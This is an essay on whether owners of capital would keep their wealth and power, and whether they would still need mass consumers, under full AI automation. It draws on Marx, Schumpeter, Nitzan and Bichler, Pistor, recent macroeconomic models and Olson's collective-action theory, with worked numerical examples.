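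Schumpeter thought business owners were poor at politics. For centuries kings and aristocrats had governed on their behalf, with a prestige that merchants lacked. "The stock exchange is a poor substitute for the Holy Grail," he wrote. He argued that capitalism had removed these protectors along with the rest of the feudal order. It was also weakening the family, which had given owners a reason to save for a future they wouldn't live to see. The trusts and thrifty AI systems that Trammell and Patel expect could replace that motive, but they wouldn't give anyone a reason to defend the wealth.

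Owners may not need much will to defend their property, however, if an AI system can follow company votes, bring lawsuits and lobby politicians for them at little cost. This works only if the system acts in their interest. History also counts against Schumpeter so far, since shareholders who pay little attention to their companies still own them more than eighty years after he wrote, though he called a century a "short run" in these matters. People evidently don't lose their property through indifference alone; someone else must also want it and be able to take it.

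### The power to withhold

Nitzan and Bichler don't think owners were ever paid for being useful. *Accumulation and sabotage*, a chapter of their book *Capital as Power* (2009), builds on the American economist Thorstein Veblen's distinction between industry and business. Industry is the cooperative work of making things, which depends on knowledge that a whole community has built up. A semiconductor factory would have been worthless in Veblen's time, because nobody could have run it or used its output. Nitzan and Bichler conclude that nobody can work out how much any one machine contributes to production.

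Business is investment for profit. An owner brings to it the legal right to withhold something that production needs, and other people pay her not to use that right. Veblen called this kind of interference with production sabotage. Nitzan and Bichler apply the word widely, including to patents, idle factories, advertising and influence over governments.

They measure the resulting power by capitalisation, the value that investors put today on the earnings they expect in future. If earnings are steady,

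*V* = *E*/*r*,

where *V* is the value of the firm, *E* its expected yearly earnings and *r* the yearly return that investors require. The example firm is worth $10 billion if investors expect $500 million a year and require 5%. If a change in patent law halved its expected earnings, it would be worth $5 billion, with the same mines and the same machines. Laws, wars and public opinion can all affect earnings, so Nitzan and Bichler see the price of a company as a measure of its owners' power over society.

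Owners' power depends on how they do relative to each other. According to Nitzan (1998), in *Differential accumulation*, absentee owners mainly aim to "beat the average" rather than maximize profit. If a crash halves the value of all the world's capital but takes only 20% off the example firm, its shareholders are $2 billion poorer. But their share of the world's capital has grown by 60%, the reverse of dilution, so they have gained by Nitzan's measure. The collapse of an industry therefore need not weaken its dominant owners, as long as it hurts other owners more.

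Restriction benefits owners only up to a point. Bichler and Nitzan (2023), in *The Business of Strategic Sabotage*, describe a hump-shaped relationship between restriction and capital's share of income. With no restriction, owners would have nothing to charge for and their share would be zero. The share rises as restriction grows, but eventually the damage provokes resistance and weakens society, and the share falls. If industry stopped completely, business would end too.

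To test this, they used US unemployment as a stand-in for restriction and compared it with capital's share of national income (corporate profit plus net interest) from 1933 to 2020. Until the mid-1940s, unemployment fell and capital's share rose. After that, lower unemployment went with a lower capital share, which was down to 12% in the five years ending in 1949. The share was highest when unemployment was around 6.5%, close to its long-run average.

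In 2022 Nicolas Villarreal accused Bichler and Nitzan of picking definitions and averages that gave the result they wanted. They replied by repeating the exercise with domestic instead of national income, with four measures of profit, and with raw data as well as averages over three, five and ten years, and the bend appeared each time. They rejected the broadest measure of capital income because it includes the earnings of small proprietors and the rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves.

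Bichler and Nitzan's reply deals with the charge of cherry-picking better than it supports their theory. All the evidence for one side of the hump comes from a single episode, the recovery from the Great Depression and the Second World War. Both sides also have a more ordinary explanation that doesn't require owners to sabotage anything. Profits collapse in a deep slump because firms can't sell their goods, and in normal times low unemployment helps workers bargain for higher pay. Bichler and Nitzan also define industry to include anything that helps it, so business can only harm industry or have no effect on it, and no data could contradict that.

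Under full automation, unemployment would no longer indicate how much production owners were withholding, since nearly everyone could be out of work while the machines ran at full capacity. Owners could still deny their machines to anyone who needed them, employed or not, but they could charge for access only if someone could pay. People without wages couldn't pay much for computing time, so owners might mostly charge one another. A mining company could demand more money from a chip maker by threatening to cut off its supplies, and the chip maker could do the same to the company that supplies the mine's AI systems.

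Withholding output also costs the owner money, as Marx's remark about idle machinery suggests. If the example firm cuts its output by 10%, it has to raise prices by about 11% to keep the same revenue, and its idle machines keep losing value. It could manage this only if rivals were slow to replace the missing output. So the theory fits best where a few firms control something that others can't easily replace.

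Nitzan doubts that individual owners are in charge even today. In an online discussion, *Privatising Sovereignty* (2022), he wrote that the inner logic of capital governs capitalism, and that even the Rockefellers and the Musks are subject to it. An owner who stops trying to beat the average loses ground to those who keep trying. If he is right, one set of owners could lose power to another without much change in how the economy works.

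### Capital as legal code

An owner's power to withhold a machine depends on courts and police who will stop other people from using it. In *The Code of Capital* (2019), Katharina Pistor, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that almost any asset can become capital if lawyers give it the right legal coding and a state backs that coding. The coding gives the asset four attributes. Priority ranks the holder's claim above competing ones, and durability makes it last. Universality makes the claim hold against everyone, not just the other party to a contract. Convertibility lets the holder exchange the asset for state money when private buyers disappear.

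Company law does some of this for the example firm. If one of its shareholders goes bankrupt, her creditors can take her shares but not a piece of the mine. If the firm goes bankrupt, its creditors can't take her house. Patents rely on law even more. As Scot Griffin points out in *Privatising Sovereignty*, a patent gives its owner only the right to exclude others. An inventor may not be free to make her own patented invention if someone else holds a patent on one of its components.

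A change in the law can therefore destroy capital without damaging any equipment. Pistor gives the example of Myriad Genetics, an American company that held patents on two human genes. Some mutations in these genes greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that isolating a naturally occurring stretch of DNA was not enough to make it patentable. Myriad kept its laboratories but lost part of its right to exclude competitors. A government could similarly weaken the owners of AI systems by narrowing their patents or refusing to enforce some of their contracts.

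Workers play no part in Pistor's legal definition of capital, so full automation wouldn't in itself weaken anyone's title. Marx argued in 1859, however, that legal relations can't be understood on their own, because they grow out of the material conditions of life. On that view, a change in the law mostly reflects a shift in power that has already happened. Pistor's evidence suggests that law plays a larger role. Lawyers create much of the legal protection for assets in private, one deal at a time, and two similar assets can end up with very different protection. Marx's objection still applies to the largest changes, because a legislature that cancelled the title to every data centre would need the power to make the owners comply.

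Owners with machines to guard their property might also try to manage without the state. That could work for a mine, but not for shares, patents or loans, which have value only because other people honour them or a court makes them do so. At the example firm, whoever was in charge would control the machines guarding the mine. Without a court, one of its ten thousand shareholders could do little if the managers stopped paying dividends.

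Owners can sometimes escape a change in the law by choosing another country's law. Pistor stresses that many international contracts use the law of England or of New York State, wherever the parties do business. Choosing foreign law protects financial claims better than buildings, since a government can always send officials to a data centre on its own territory. But the government may not want to. Mancur Olson argued that rulers who expect to stay in power gain from protecting property, and Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast explained property rights partly as a way for powerful groups to keep the peace among themselves.

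Of the four theories, full automation affects the owners' position most directly in Marx's and Schumpeter's, because it removes the worker from Marx's and the entrepreneur from Schumpeter's. The other two theories rely on the power to exclude people and the law behind that power, both of which could remain after labour is no longer needed.

| Theory | What holds capital in its owners' hands | What breaks the hold | Who gains |
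|---|---|---|---|
| Marx | People without property have to work for wages | Private ownership holds production back, and organised workers take over | Workers, as common owners |
| Schumpeter | Owners bring in new products and methods, and someone is willing to defend their property | Innovation no longer needs them, and shareholders won't fight for their firms | Salaried administrators in a socialist economy |
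| Nitzan and Bichler | Owners can withhold what others need | Restriction goes so far that it causes resistance or breakdown, or rivals grow faster | Often rival owners |
| Pistor | Legal coding, backed by a state | The law changes, or the state stops enforcing it | Whoever the new rules favour |

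## Would owners still gain from an economy that serves everyone else?

Owners might seem to need everyone else as customers, even if their property is secure and their machines never tire. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas traces this argument to the writers Martin Ford and Jaron Lanier. Imas reports Ford's reasoning that mass production must decline once machines do most of the work, because the people who depend on jobs for their income also buy the products. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, also asks what happens when nobody can afford what robots make. If the argument is right, owners have a selfish reason to make sure other people have money to spend.

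It mixes up two possibilities. In a slump, machines stand idle because workers have lost their wages and nobody else has started to spend more. But an economy could run at full capacity and make different things, for owners, for investment and for other machines.

Imas illustrates the slump with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Machines take over all the fishing and harvesting, so the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the owners want 200 items in total, although the machines could produce 10,000.

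His essay also gives a numerical example, in which an economy produces 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. Workers spend 90% of any extra income and owners 20%. Automation then cuts the workers' share to 5% and prices by 30%. If nobody invests, output falls to about 52, but owners receive 95% of it, or about 50, up from 40. When Imas lets firms invest according to the sales they expect, output falls further, to about 37, and owners would get about 35. As the first case shows, the economy can shrink by about half while its owners get richer, so a drop in output alone isn't evidence that they need customers.

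### Can owners profit by paying their customers?

Owners as a group can't make money by giving people money to buy their products. If they give people $100, and people spend all of it on products that cost the owners $20 to make, the owners get their $100 back but are $20 worse off.

An individual owner can gain from giving people money to spend if others provide most of it. If she contributes $1 of the $100 given out, and her firm receives $10 of the resulting sales on goods that cost $2 to make, she gains $7. The demand argument is therefore strongest for owners whose products people would buy if they had a little more money.

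### Necessities and luxuries

Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, bases a model on that difference. People in the model buy one unit of the most basic good, then one of the next most basic, and so on until their money runs out. Anyone can make any good by an old method. For each good, one owner also has a modern method, which costs less per unit but needs a fixed staff of skilled workers, so it is worthwhile only if enough people buy the good. The owner charges what the old method costs, because competitors would take the sales at a higher price.

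The skilled staff are also the middle class. Their pay lets them buy goods further up the list, which gives the owners who sell those goods a mass market. If AI replaces the staff, every owner saves the fixed cost, but the former staff now earn no more than anyone else. Owners who sell necessities still sell to everybody, at a lower cost, while those who sell luxuries (here, anything only the middle class could afford) lose their market.

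A government could respond by taxing profits to pay everyone a basic income. The number of goods each person can then buy is

*n* = *l* / [*c*₀(1 − *t*) + *c*₁*t*],

where *l* is income from labour, *c*₀ the unit cost of the old method, *c*₁ that of the modern one, and *t* the tax rate. Let *l* and *c*₀ be 1 and *c*₁ be 0.2. The list of goods is continuous, so good 1.5 is the one people reach when they can afford 1.5 units of variety.

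| | No tax | Tax of 41.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income per person | 0 | 0.5 |
| Goods each person can buy | 1 | 1.5 |
| Profit after tax, owner of good 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| Profit after tax, owner of good 1.5 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Profit after tax, all owners together | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The owner of good 0.5 wants no tax, since people buy her product anyway. The owner of good 1.5 wants a tax of 41.7%, just enough to get people to buy his product. A higher tax would reduce his profit without bringing him more customers.

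The outcome then depends on how owners influence policy. If the owner of good 1.5 can decide alone, he gets his tax, as long as the state can collect it. If the state can collect no more than 30%, people can afford only 1.3 goods and he earns nothing. If skilled workers bought his product before AI, he would then prefer to block AI to keep the middle class employed.

If owners bid for policy with money, the owners of necessities win. In the example, the tax costs the owners of goods up to 1 a total of 0.33, while the owners of goods between 1 and 1.5 gain 0.23. Saint-Paul shows more generally that lobbying drives the tax to zero. But if owners of necessities expect heavy redistribution whatever they do, for example because of popular pressure, they may try to block AI themselves. Owners who value staying in business for its own sake would also pay more to block it.

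The basic income costs the owners 0.1 in total, which is the cost of making the extra half unit for each person. If the modern method cost 0.02 instead of 0.2, the same basic income would cost them only 0.01. Better technology therefore makes it cheap for owners to support consumers, but never profitable for them as a group.

The model covers partial automation, because AI replaces only the skilled staff and all production still needs ordinary labour. If labour income were zero, the formula would give people nothing at any tax rate, since there would be no sales and so no profits to tax.

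It also leaves out most of what owners buy. Saint-Paul reasonably assumes that owners are too few to create a mass market for any good, but they still spend their profits. Without the tax, only a fifth of all labour is needed to make the goods that ordinary people buy. For everyone to have work, the other four fifths must make things for the owners by the old method. Most people in this economy therefore already produce what the owners consume, and nothing in the model ends that arrangement.

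### Why competing firms lay off too many workers

An owner may want other firms' workers to have money and still replace her own workers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this as a game between *N* identical firms. The firms simultaneously choose what share of their jobs to automate, and all of them know the consequences.

Replacing a worker saves a firm *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI. Each further job is harder to automate than the last, and *k* measures how quickly that difficulty grows. Each replaced worker also spends less on the industry's products. The loss, ℓ, is the part of the wage that the worker doesn't recover through a new job or benefits, multiplied by the share of income that workers spend in the industry. Because the firms divide sales equally, a firm that replaces a worker bears only ℓ/*N* of that loss. It therefore automates a share

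(*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*

of its jobs, while the share that would maximise the firms' combined profit is

(*s* − ℓ)/*k*.

One of the paper's examples has seven firms. AI costs 30% of a wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their income, and workers spend half their income in the industry. That makes *s* 0.7 of a wage and ℓ 0.35. With *k* equal to one wage, each firm automates 65% of its jobs, although all seven would earn more if each automated 35%. Compared with no automation, profit per original job rises by 1.6% of a wage at 65% automation and would rise by 6.1% at 35%.

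Even a firm that foresees this has no reason to stop early. If one firm stopped after automating 35% of its jobs while the other six went on to 65%, its profit per job would fall by 2.9% of a wage, because it would give up savings and most of the spending it preserved would go to its rivals. A monopolist would stop at 35%. With a very large number of firms, each would automate 70% of its jobs and the gain in profit would disappear.

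Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six remedies for excess automation, meaning automation beyond the level that would be best for firms as a group.

| Remedy | Effect on the excess | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income for everyone | None | Firms sell more whether or not they automate |
| Tax on profits | None | The most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable after it |
| Retraining | Shrinks it | Displaced workers recover more of their income |
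| Company shares for workers | Shrinks it | Some profit returns to the industry as spending |
| Agreement between firms | Shrinks it only if members comply | Each member earns more by breaking the agreement |
| Tax on each automated job | Removes it | Each firm pays for the sales that its rivals lose |

In the example, the tax would be 30% of a wage for each automated job. A firm already bears one seventh of the lost spending, and the tax charges it for the other six sevenths. Owners would gain only if they got the revenue back. If the government kept it, their profit would be lower than in the trap and lower than with no automation. So they might well oppose the tax, even though it corrects a mistake that hurts them.

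The results depend on how much income displaced workers recover. If they recover all of it, the excess automation disappears, and if they move to better-paid work, firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that people who lost their jobs to past technologies usually suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. Advanced automation would leave fewer jobs to move to, so benefits would have to replace more of the lost pay.

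The basic model's assumption that owners spend nothing in the industry is more questionable. If they spent half their profits there, the seven firms would behave as if there were only four and would automate 61% of jobs, still far above 35%. But the model leaves out investment, and it counts money spent in other industries or paid to AI suppliers as lost. Across a whole economy, that money is revenue for other firms. The basic model also holds physical output constant, so weak demand lowers prices and leaves no goods unsold. Buyers therefore gain part of what owners lose in revenue, because they pay less for products.

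The trap also depends on some jobs being expensive to automate. Firms in the example would do best to stop after automating 35% of jobs because the next job costs too much to replace. If installing AI cost nothing, each replacement would save 0.7 of a wage and reduce the industry's sales by 0.35 of a wage, so even firms acting together would replace everyone. As AI becomes cheaper, the saving approaches a full wage, which is the most a worker could spend in the industry. The trap could therefore cost owners a lot of money during the transition, but it gives them no reason to keep employing people once AI is cheap and easy to install.

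Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for profits that fall while firms lay off workers. They add that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to produce this pattern.

### What governments and central banks can do about a slump

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model a whole economy with investment, in which workers spend everything they earn, owners save much of their income, and wages adjust slowly. In their numerical example, automation raises the capital share from 40% to 43% and lets the economy produce 10% more.

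If the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) where it was, that extra output never appears. Income moves from workers to owners, who spend less of it, and firms that expect weak sales don't invest enough to make up the difference. In this version of the model, total income from capital stays the same. Since that income is now 43% of output instead of 40%, output must be 7% lower. The central bank could instead set interest rates to keep everyone employed. The long-run changes, which follow from the paper's figures, are very different:

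| | Real interest rate held fixed | Full employment |
|---|---|---|
| Output | −7% | +10% |
| Workers' income | −12% | +5% |
| Income from capital | 0% | +18% |

Owners thus have a good reason to want the slump prevented, since it costs them an 18% gain. But they lose none of their existing income, while workers lose an eighth of theirs. An owner who fears inflation or taxes more than missing a boom might accept the slump.

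Low interest rates encourage firms to invest and owners to spend, but Fornaro and Wolf find two problems with relying on them. At first, automation reduces the demand for labour, so full employment requires lower real pay. Employers rarely cut wages in money terms, so prices have to rise instead, and the central bank must accept some inflation. Later, once the burst of investment ends, full employment may require an interest rate below zero, and central banks can hardly cut rates that far.

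A wage subsidy funded by a fixed tax on owners helps with both problems. It holds down prices by making labour cheaper for firms and gives workers more to spend. At full employment, however, it also pushes up interest rates and discourages some investment. Fornaro and Wolf show that policy could decide between a slump and a boom, but they stress that they are not predicting a slump.

A wage subsidy has less effect as wages disappear. In an economy where workers receive 1% of total income, raising their pay by 10% would increase their spending by 0.1% of total income. Governments would then have to give people money or capital directly, or rely on owners to do the spending.

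*More on the economics of AGI* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) quotes the trading firm Citadel on what it would take for AI to cause a lasting fall in demand. Firms would have to adopt AI much faster, AI would have to replace nearly all labour, and computing would have to expand without limit, while governments did nothing and investment absorbed almost none of the income that owners save. Citadel offers the list as a reason for calm, but full automation would largely meet the three conditions about technology. A lasting slump would then depend on how governments responded and how much of owners' savings investment absorbed.

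### Producing for owners and machines

Suppose the example firm's mine sells copper to a robot maker. The robot maker sells robots to a power company, which sells electricity to the mine. Every sale has a buyer who can pay, and no household takes part. The owners take some of the output for themselves and use the rest to build more mines, robots and power stations.

The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky defended this possibility in the 1890s. *Short note on the supermultiplier* (2020) summarises his argument that a capitalist economy can in principle keep growing as long as capitalists put all their savings into new capital goods, because such an economy produces for profit and not to satisfy human needs. He blamed gluts on a lack of proportion between industries. Rosa Luxemburg rejected his theory in a chapter of *The Accumulation of Capital*. Bukharin, in *Imperialism and the Accumulation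 of Capital* (1925), agreed that growing production widens its own market, partly by raising capitalists' income, but he held that "a certain state of consumption is one of the elements of proportion".

Even if Tugan-Baranovsky was right about where the economy would end up, the transition could be painful because the mix of goods produced would have to change. Suppose an economy spends 60 on workers' consumption, 15 on owners' consumption and 25 on investment. If the workers' income passes to owners who want to invest all of it, investment has to rise from 25 to 85. Bakeries and budget airlines can't make robots, and chip factories can't triple their output in a year. Until owners have built the right factories, some machines will stand idle and others will be in short supply.

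In his essay, Imas calculates that investment would have to rise from 15% of output to over 50% to prevent a slump, which he calls unrealistic unless there are many more opportunities for profitable investment. Machines that can build machines would be such an opportunity. Imas, too, thinks the economy would probably not shrink. In a June 2026 podcast interview with Patel, he said that for this to happen, owners would have to reach a hard limit on what they want to buy and also leave their savings uninvested. Patel replied that it would be crazy for people with AGI not to want more data centres to run it on.

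Some owners may never feel they have enough. In the same interview, Trammell gave the examples of someone who wants to explore the universe and people competing for political or religious influence, who always have a reason to outspend each other. Owners like these would save more than the rest and come to hold most of the wealth. The economy would then increasingly produce what they wanted. Imas objected that rich people have usually accumulated wealth to be admired, and then spent it on things like libraries.

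That objection affects what the economy makes, but the economy still wouldn't need mass consumers. A library built by robots creates demand for steel and electricity, just as a factory does. Demand would fail only if owners neither spent nor invested, and a few very ambitious owners might be enough to prevent that. It is harder to say how long those few would take to own most of the economy, and a slump could happen in the meantime.

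After weak US growth in the first half of 2025, Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute argued that high share prices had so far done more for demand than AI investment, because they encouraged shareholders to spend. He rejected some commentators' claim that only AI spending had kept the country out of recession, though he thought it could become true. He also expected AI-driven spending to be fragile. Owners can evidently support a good deal of demand, but not very reliably, since their spending depends on share prices that can fall quickly.

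Investment can also absorb output without making owners richer, when it only replaces worn-out machinery. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models an economy in which machinery wears out faster as automation increases. When automation rises from zero to 0.25 on the model's scale, the share of output used to replace worn-out capital rises from 11% to 22%. Consumption falls from 89% of output to 74%, and total output falls by 12%.

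A forecast that owners will prosper also can't settle the question if it assumes that they invest everything they save. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) acknowledges that it makes this assumption. In its model, saving equals investment by construction and output is always at its potential, so the slump that people fear most can't occur.

### Workers as savers

Workers also help to pay for machines, mostly through their pensions and other savings. *Robots Are Us*, by Kotlikoff and three co-authors, models an economy in which the main danger is that these savings fall. Each generation works and saves when young, then spends everything before it dies. Longer-lasting software at first raises demand for the people who write it. Later, the accumulated software competes with them and wages fall, so the young save less and the economy has less capital. In one simulation that Imas describes,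 national income rises by 7.8% and then drops to 4.2% below where it started, while the capital stock shrinks by 65%. When people save much more, the same technology leaves them permanently better off.

The gloomy result depends on old people leaving nothing behind. But the fortunes that owners do leave have often been spent too. In the podcast interview, Trammell said that heirs had squandered them and foundations had used them up. Patel thought this could change if owners lived much longer, or could set up trusts that kept accumulating wealth as they would have.

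*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines breakaway as the point at which people who own machines and AI systems save enough to pay for further automation without workers' savings. Suppose output is 100 and automation needs 25 of investment a year. Workers earn 50 and save 5, while owners earn 50 and save 20, which leaves the owners 5 short. If owners keep saving 40% of their income, they no longer need workers' savings once they earn 62.5.

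This could happen even if total output fell to 90, as long as owners received 62.5 of it. A shift of income towards owners can therefore weaken consumer demand and bring breakaway closer at the same time. Edhan and Hellman also find that far-sighted investors may start to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful, because they expect the savings to run out.

### Which owners would still want mass consumers?

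Owners have the strongest reason to keep ordinary people solvent if their capital is hard to use for anything else and they sell things that people give up when money is short. Likely examples are makers of family cars, owners of holiday resorts, and banks that have lent to households. Producers of basic food have less reason to pay for redistribution while people have some income, because even fairly poor people buy food. If wages disappeared completely, food producers would need redistribution as much as the car makers.

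The example firm's businesses differ in how much they depend on households. Its mines can sell to anyone who is building something, and its data centres can switch from running shopping sites to designing robots if another customer will pay. Its factories matter most. The shareholders depend on households if the factories make cheap furniture, but hardly at all if the factories make machine tools.

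This kind of dependence lasts about as long as the equipment. At the 15% yearly rate of wear that Fornaro and Wolf assume, a factory loses half its value in just over four years and four fifths in ten. Instead of repairing it, its owners can put the money into another kind of factory. Land in a holiday resort doesn't wear out, so its owner would depend on holidaymakers for longer, unless someone wanted the site for another use, such as a power station.

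People who own a bit of everything have a different interest. They would gain from preventing a slump, so they have reason to support low interest rates and perhaps temporary payments to workers. That reason disappears once machines can build machines and owners' savings can pay for them. Supporting consumers might cost little by then, but owners would have other uses for the money. At a return of 20% a year, a dollar invested instead would grow to about six dollars in ten years.

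The need for customers would give owners only a temporary reason to share their wealth. Shareholders in a car maker might campaign for a basic income for ten years, then stop because the factory now makes robots instead of cars. Owners might still share for other reasons, such as kindness or fear of revolt.

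## Can owners act together, and who takes over when they fail?

Even owners who don't need mass consumers need courts, payment networks, power grids and public order. They all gain when these things work, and each gains most if the others pay for the upkeep. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that a large group may fail to pursue a goal that every member wants, even if they all agree on how to reach it. One member's contribution makes almost no difference to the result, and she benefits whether or not she contributed. Olson also argued, against Marx, that if capitalists are as selfish and calculating as Marx thought, a rational capitalist will ignore the interests of his class and look after his own business.

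In Olson's account, large groups act if someone can force the members to pay or reward only those who do. Small groups can sometimes manage without either. Suppose the first $1 billion spent on protecting a payment network saves owners $20 billion in losses, a second billion saves another $5 billion, and a third saves another $2 billion. As a group, owners would gain from spending all three. An owner with 1% of all capital would save only $200 million from the first billion, so she wouldn't pay for it alone. An owner with 10% would pay for the first billion, and one with 30% would pay for the first two. The other owners would then get 70% of the benefit for nothing, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

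If fewer people own the capital, they should therefore get better at this kind of upkeep, though they would probably still do too little of it. Ten owners with equal shares, for example, might do nothing for a long time because each hopes another will pay.

### Leaving the upkeep to officials

Owners now help to pay for courts and police mostly because the state taxes them. In *Revising State Theory*, the sociologist Fred Block (1987) based his theory of the capitalist state on a division of labour between capitalists and the people who run the state. In his view, capitalists understand their own interests as investors but generally don't know what keeps the whole system going, while politicians and officials have to think about the whole system because they lose power if the economy or public order breaks down.

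Block argues that officials usually serve capitalists anyway because a government depends on private investment for its tax revenue and much of its popularity. He describes what tends to happen when an elected left-wing government attempts major reforms, drawing on cases such as Salvador Allende's Chile. Currency traders expect inflation and sell the country's currency. The government responds with controls on prices, imports and the movement of money. These controls alarm domestic firms, which stop investing, so unemployment rises and the government loses its support or falls to a coup. Capitalists don't need to conspire for this to happen, since each is only trying to avoid a loss.

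Investors therefore have a veto that takes no organisation, but using it can work against their own long-term interests. Their confidence rises when a dictator restores order, even one who may later act against them. They also tend to oppose reforms that would help business in the long run. According to Block, much of the pressure for such reforms came from workers, who fought child labour and demanded public schools, and officials then shaped the results to suit investors and extend their own powers. The veto fails during major wars, deep depressions and postwar reconstruction, when investors have little left to withhold because investment is already very low or the government directs so much of the economy.

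Under full automation, an investment strike would still reduce tax revenue and cause shortages, but it wouldn't put anyone out of work. Officials might also find it easier to take over and run idle machines. Workers could no longer press for the reforms that investors are too short-sighted to want. Unless owners could organise themselves, they would depend more on the foresight of officials.

### How well has business organised?

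American business leaders used to be better at acting together, according to Mizruchi's *Power without Efficacy* (2007). For about three decades after the Second World War, a leading group of executives looked beyond the interests of their own firms. Through bodies such as the Committee for Economic Development, they accepted unions, regulation and some welfare spending, and occasionally supported tax increases. Mizruchi thinks they compromised because an active government and strong unions gave them reason to, not because they were generous. The big commercial banks, which lent to every industry, settled disputes between firms and restrained reckless executives.

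In the 1970s business leaders organised against unions and regulation, and by the early 1980s they had largely won. Mizruchi argues that this victory helped break up the group because its members no longer had a common opponent. The banks also lost their central position as firms found other ways to borrow, and a wave of takeovers left chief executives worrying about their own jobs. In 1983 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, proposed delaying part of a popular tax cut because it feared the budget deficit. Two decades later, after another tax cut, it again complained about a huge deficit but didn't ask for higher taxes.

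Firms have increasingly lobbied alone. Li (2025) reports in *The Deafening Silence of Big Business in Washington* that companies spent $1.85 billion on lobbying in Washington in 2012, while trade associations spent $553 million. A lobbyist for a Fortune 50 company told Li that the company sometimes stayed in an association to keep the association from doing things the company didn't want. When the Trump administration imposed tariffs in 2025, the US Chamber of Commerce decided not to challenge them in court and encouraged companies to lobby for exemptions.

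By January 2026 the government was also taking stakes in technology companies. Malay Mail (2026) reported that the Chamber's chief executive had called on business leaders to be "fearless" in defending free markets, but that analysts said these leaders feared retaliation. In an interview quoted in NextDraft's *Collective Sole*, Mizruchi said it was easy to pick off individual companies but impossible to pick off all of them at once.

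G. William Domhoff (2015), in *Is the Corporate Elite Fractured, or Is There Continuing Corporate Dominance?*, argues instead that corporate leaders remain united. Some of Mizruchi's evidence supports this. When business leaders felt threatened in the 1970s, they united quickly and defeated a pro-union bill and a proposed consumer protection agency, even though Democrats held the presidency and Congress. They have been worse at solving shared problems that need a positive plan. Mizruchi complains, in a book reviewed in Bookforum's *Born to Run Things*, that chief executives couldn't unite behind health-care reform under either Clinton or Obama, although rising costs had threatened profits for years. Owners may therefore be good at resisting a new tax but still let the electricity grid decay.

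Peter Swenson's *Capitalists against Markets* gives a more favourable account of organised employers. It argues that capitalists were essential allies of the American welfare state from the 1930s onwards, and that Swedish employers were already willing to accept much of what the Social Democrats introduced. One reason is that employers wanted protection from each other. In the early 1900s, American coal and clothing firms faced rivals who broke into the market by paying lower wages. The established firms couldn't enforce a wage floor on their own, so some bargained with unions that could.

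Korpi (2006) objects that employers more often consented to welfare programmes under pressure than promoted them. Organised workers policed the agreement in Swenson's account and pushed employers into it in Korpi's, neither of which employers could do alone. Under full automation, owners would have to find another enforcer. AI systems might make it easier to detect an owner who broke an agreement to pay for upkeep, but somebody would still have to punish her.

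### When a firm can't pay its debts

If owners fail to keep the economy running, many of their firms will run out of money. Control then usually passes to the lenders.

Suppose the example firm borrows $4 billion against its factories and spends the money on new mines. It now has assets worth $14 billion, and its ten thousand shareholders still have stakes of $1 million each. Lenders have first claim on the assets, so if the assets lose value, the shareholders bear the loss until their stakes are worth nothing.

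| Value of the firm's assets | Lenders' part | Shareholders' part | Each shareholder's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 billion | $4 billion | $10 billion | $1 million |
| $7 billion | $4 billion | $3 billion | $300,000 |
| $4.2 billion | $4 billion | $200 million | $20,000 |
| $3 billion | $3 billion | 0 | 0 |

Once the assets are worth only $3 billion, the firm can't repay what it owes. Each lender would then like to seize a data centre first, but bankruptcy law prevents this race by freezing their claims, which is another case of Olson's coercion. The court can then let the lenders exchange their debt for all the shares. They lose a quarter of their money and the old shareholders lose everything, but the mines keep working. If there are forty equal lenders, each now owns 2.5% of the firm, so the new owners will find it much easier to act together than the old ones did.

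*An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) explains why it can make sense for control of a firm to change hands when the firm does badly. In the model, a wealthy investor cares only about money, while an entrepreneur with no savings also enjoys running the firm. If the entrepreneur always has control, the investor can pay her to drop a wasteful plan, but he may then earn too little to justify investing. If the investor always has control, he may close the firm even when it is worth more to her than closing it earns him, and she can't afford to pay him to keep it open. It can therefore be best for her to have control in good times and him in bad times, which is roughly how a loan works. A later comment on the paper, with the same title, shows that this result needs an extra condition.

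The example firm's shareholders only want money, but they too could misuse control when the firm is close to default. Suppose its assets are worth $4.2 billion, and the shareholders can bet them on a project that is equally likely to raise their value to $6 billion or cut it to $1 billion. On average the bet loses $700 million. But it gives the shareholders an even chance of $2 billion instead of a certain $200 million, because the lenders would bear most of a loss. This is one reason lenders ask for a say in the firm's decisions before the money runs out.

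If many large firms default together, their lenders may fail too, and there may be no private buyer with enough money to take over.

### When the state becomes the owner

In the early 1930s, Italy's three leading banks had large shareholdings in industrial firms, many of which couldn't repay their loans. According to *The 1931 Banking Crisis in Italy* (Di Quirico, 2023), the banks also held their own shares. So when the government took over their holdings in 1933, it acquired the banks along with much of Italian industry. It put everything into a public holding company, the Institute for Industrial Reconstruction (IRI). The government bought the holdings rather than confiscating them because it wanted to rescue the banks from their bad investments.

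IRI looked temporary at the time. The Economist's *Italy. New Institute for industrial reconstruction. Liquidation of frozen assets. Bourse hopes* (1933) called it a step towards selling off the frozen assets more quickly. By 1936 IRI had disposed of almost half of what it had acquired, according to the encyclopedia entry *Istituto Per La Ricostruzione Industriale*. But the government made it permanent in 1937. *Boundaries and governance of Italian state-owned enterprise* (Toninelli and Vasta, 2010) explains that it did so because private buyers were lacking and Mussolini's regime was rearming.

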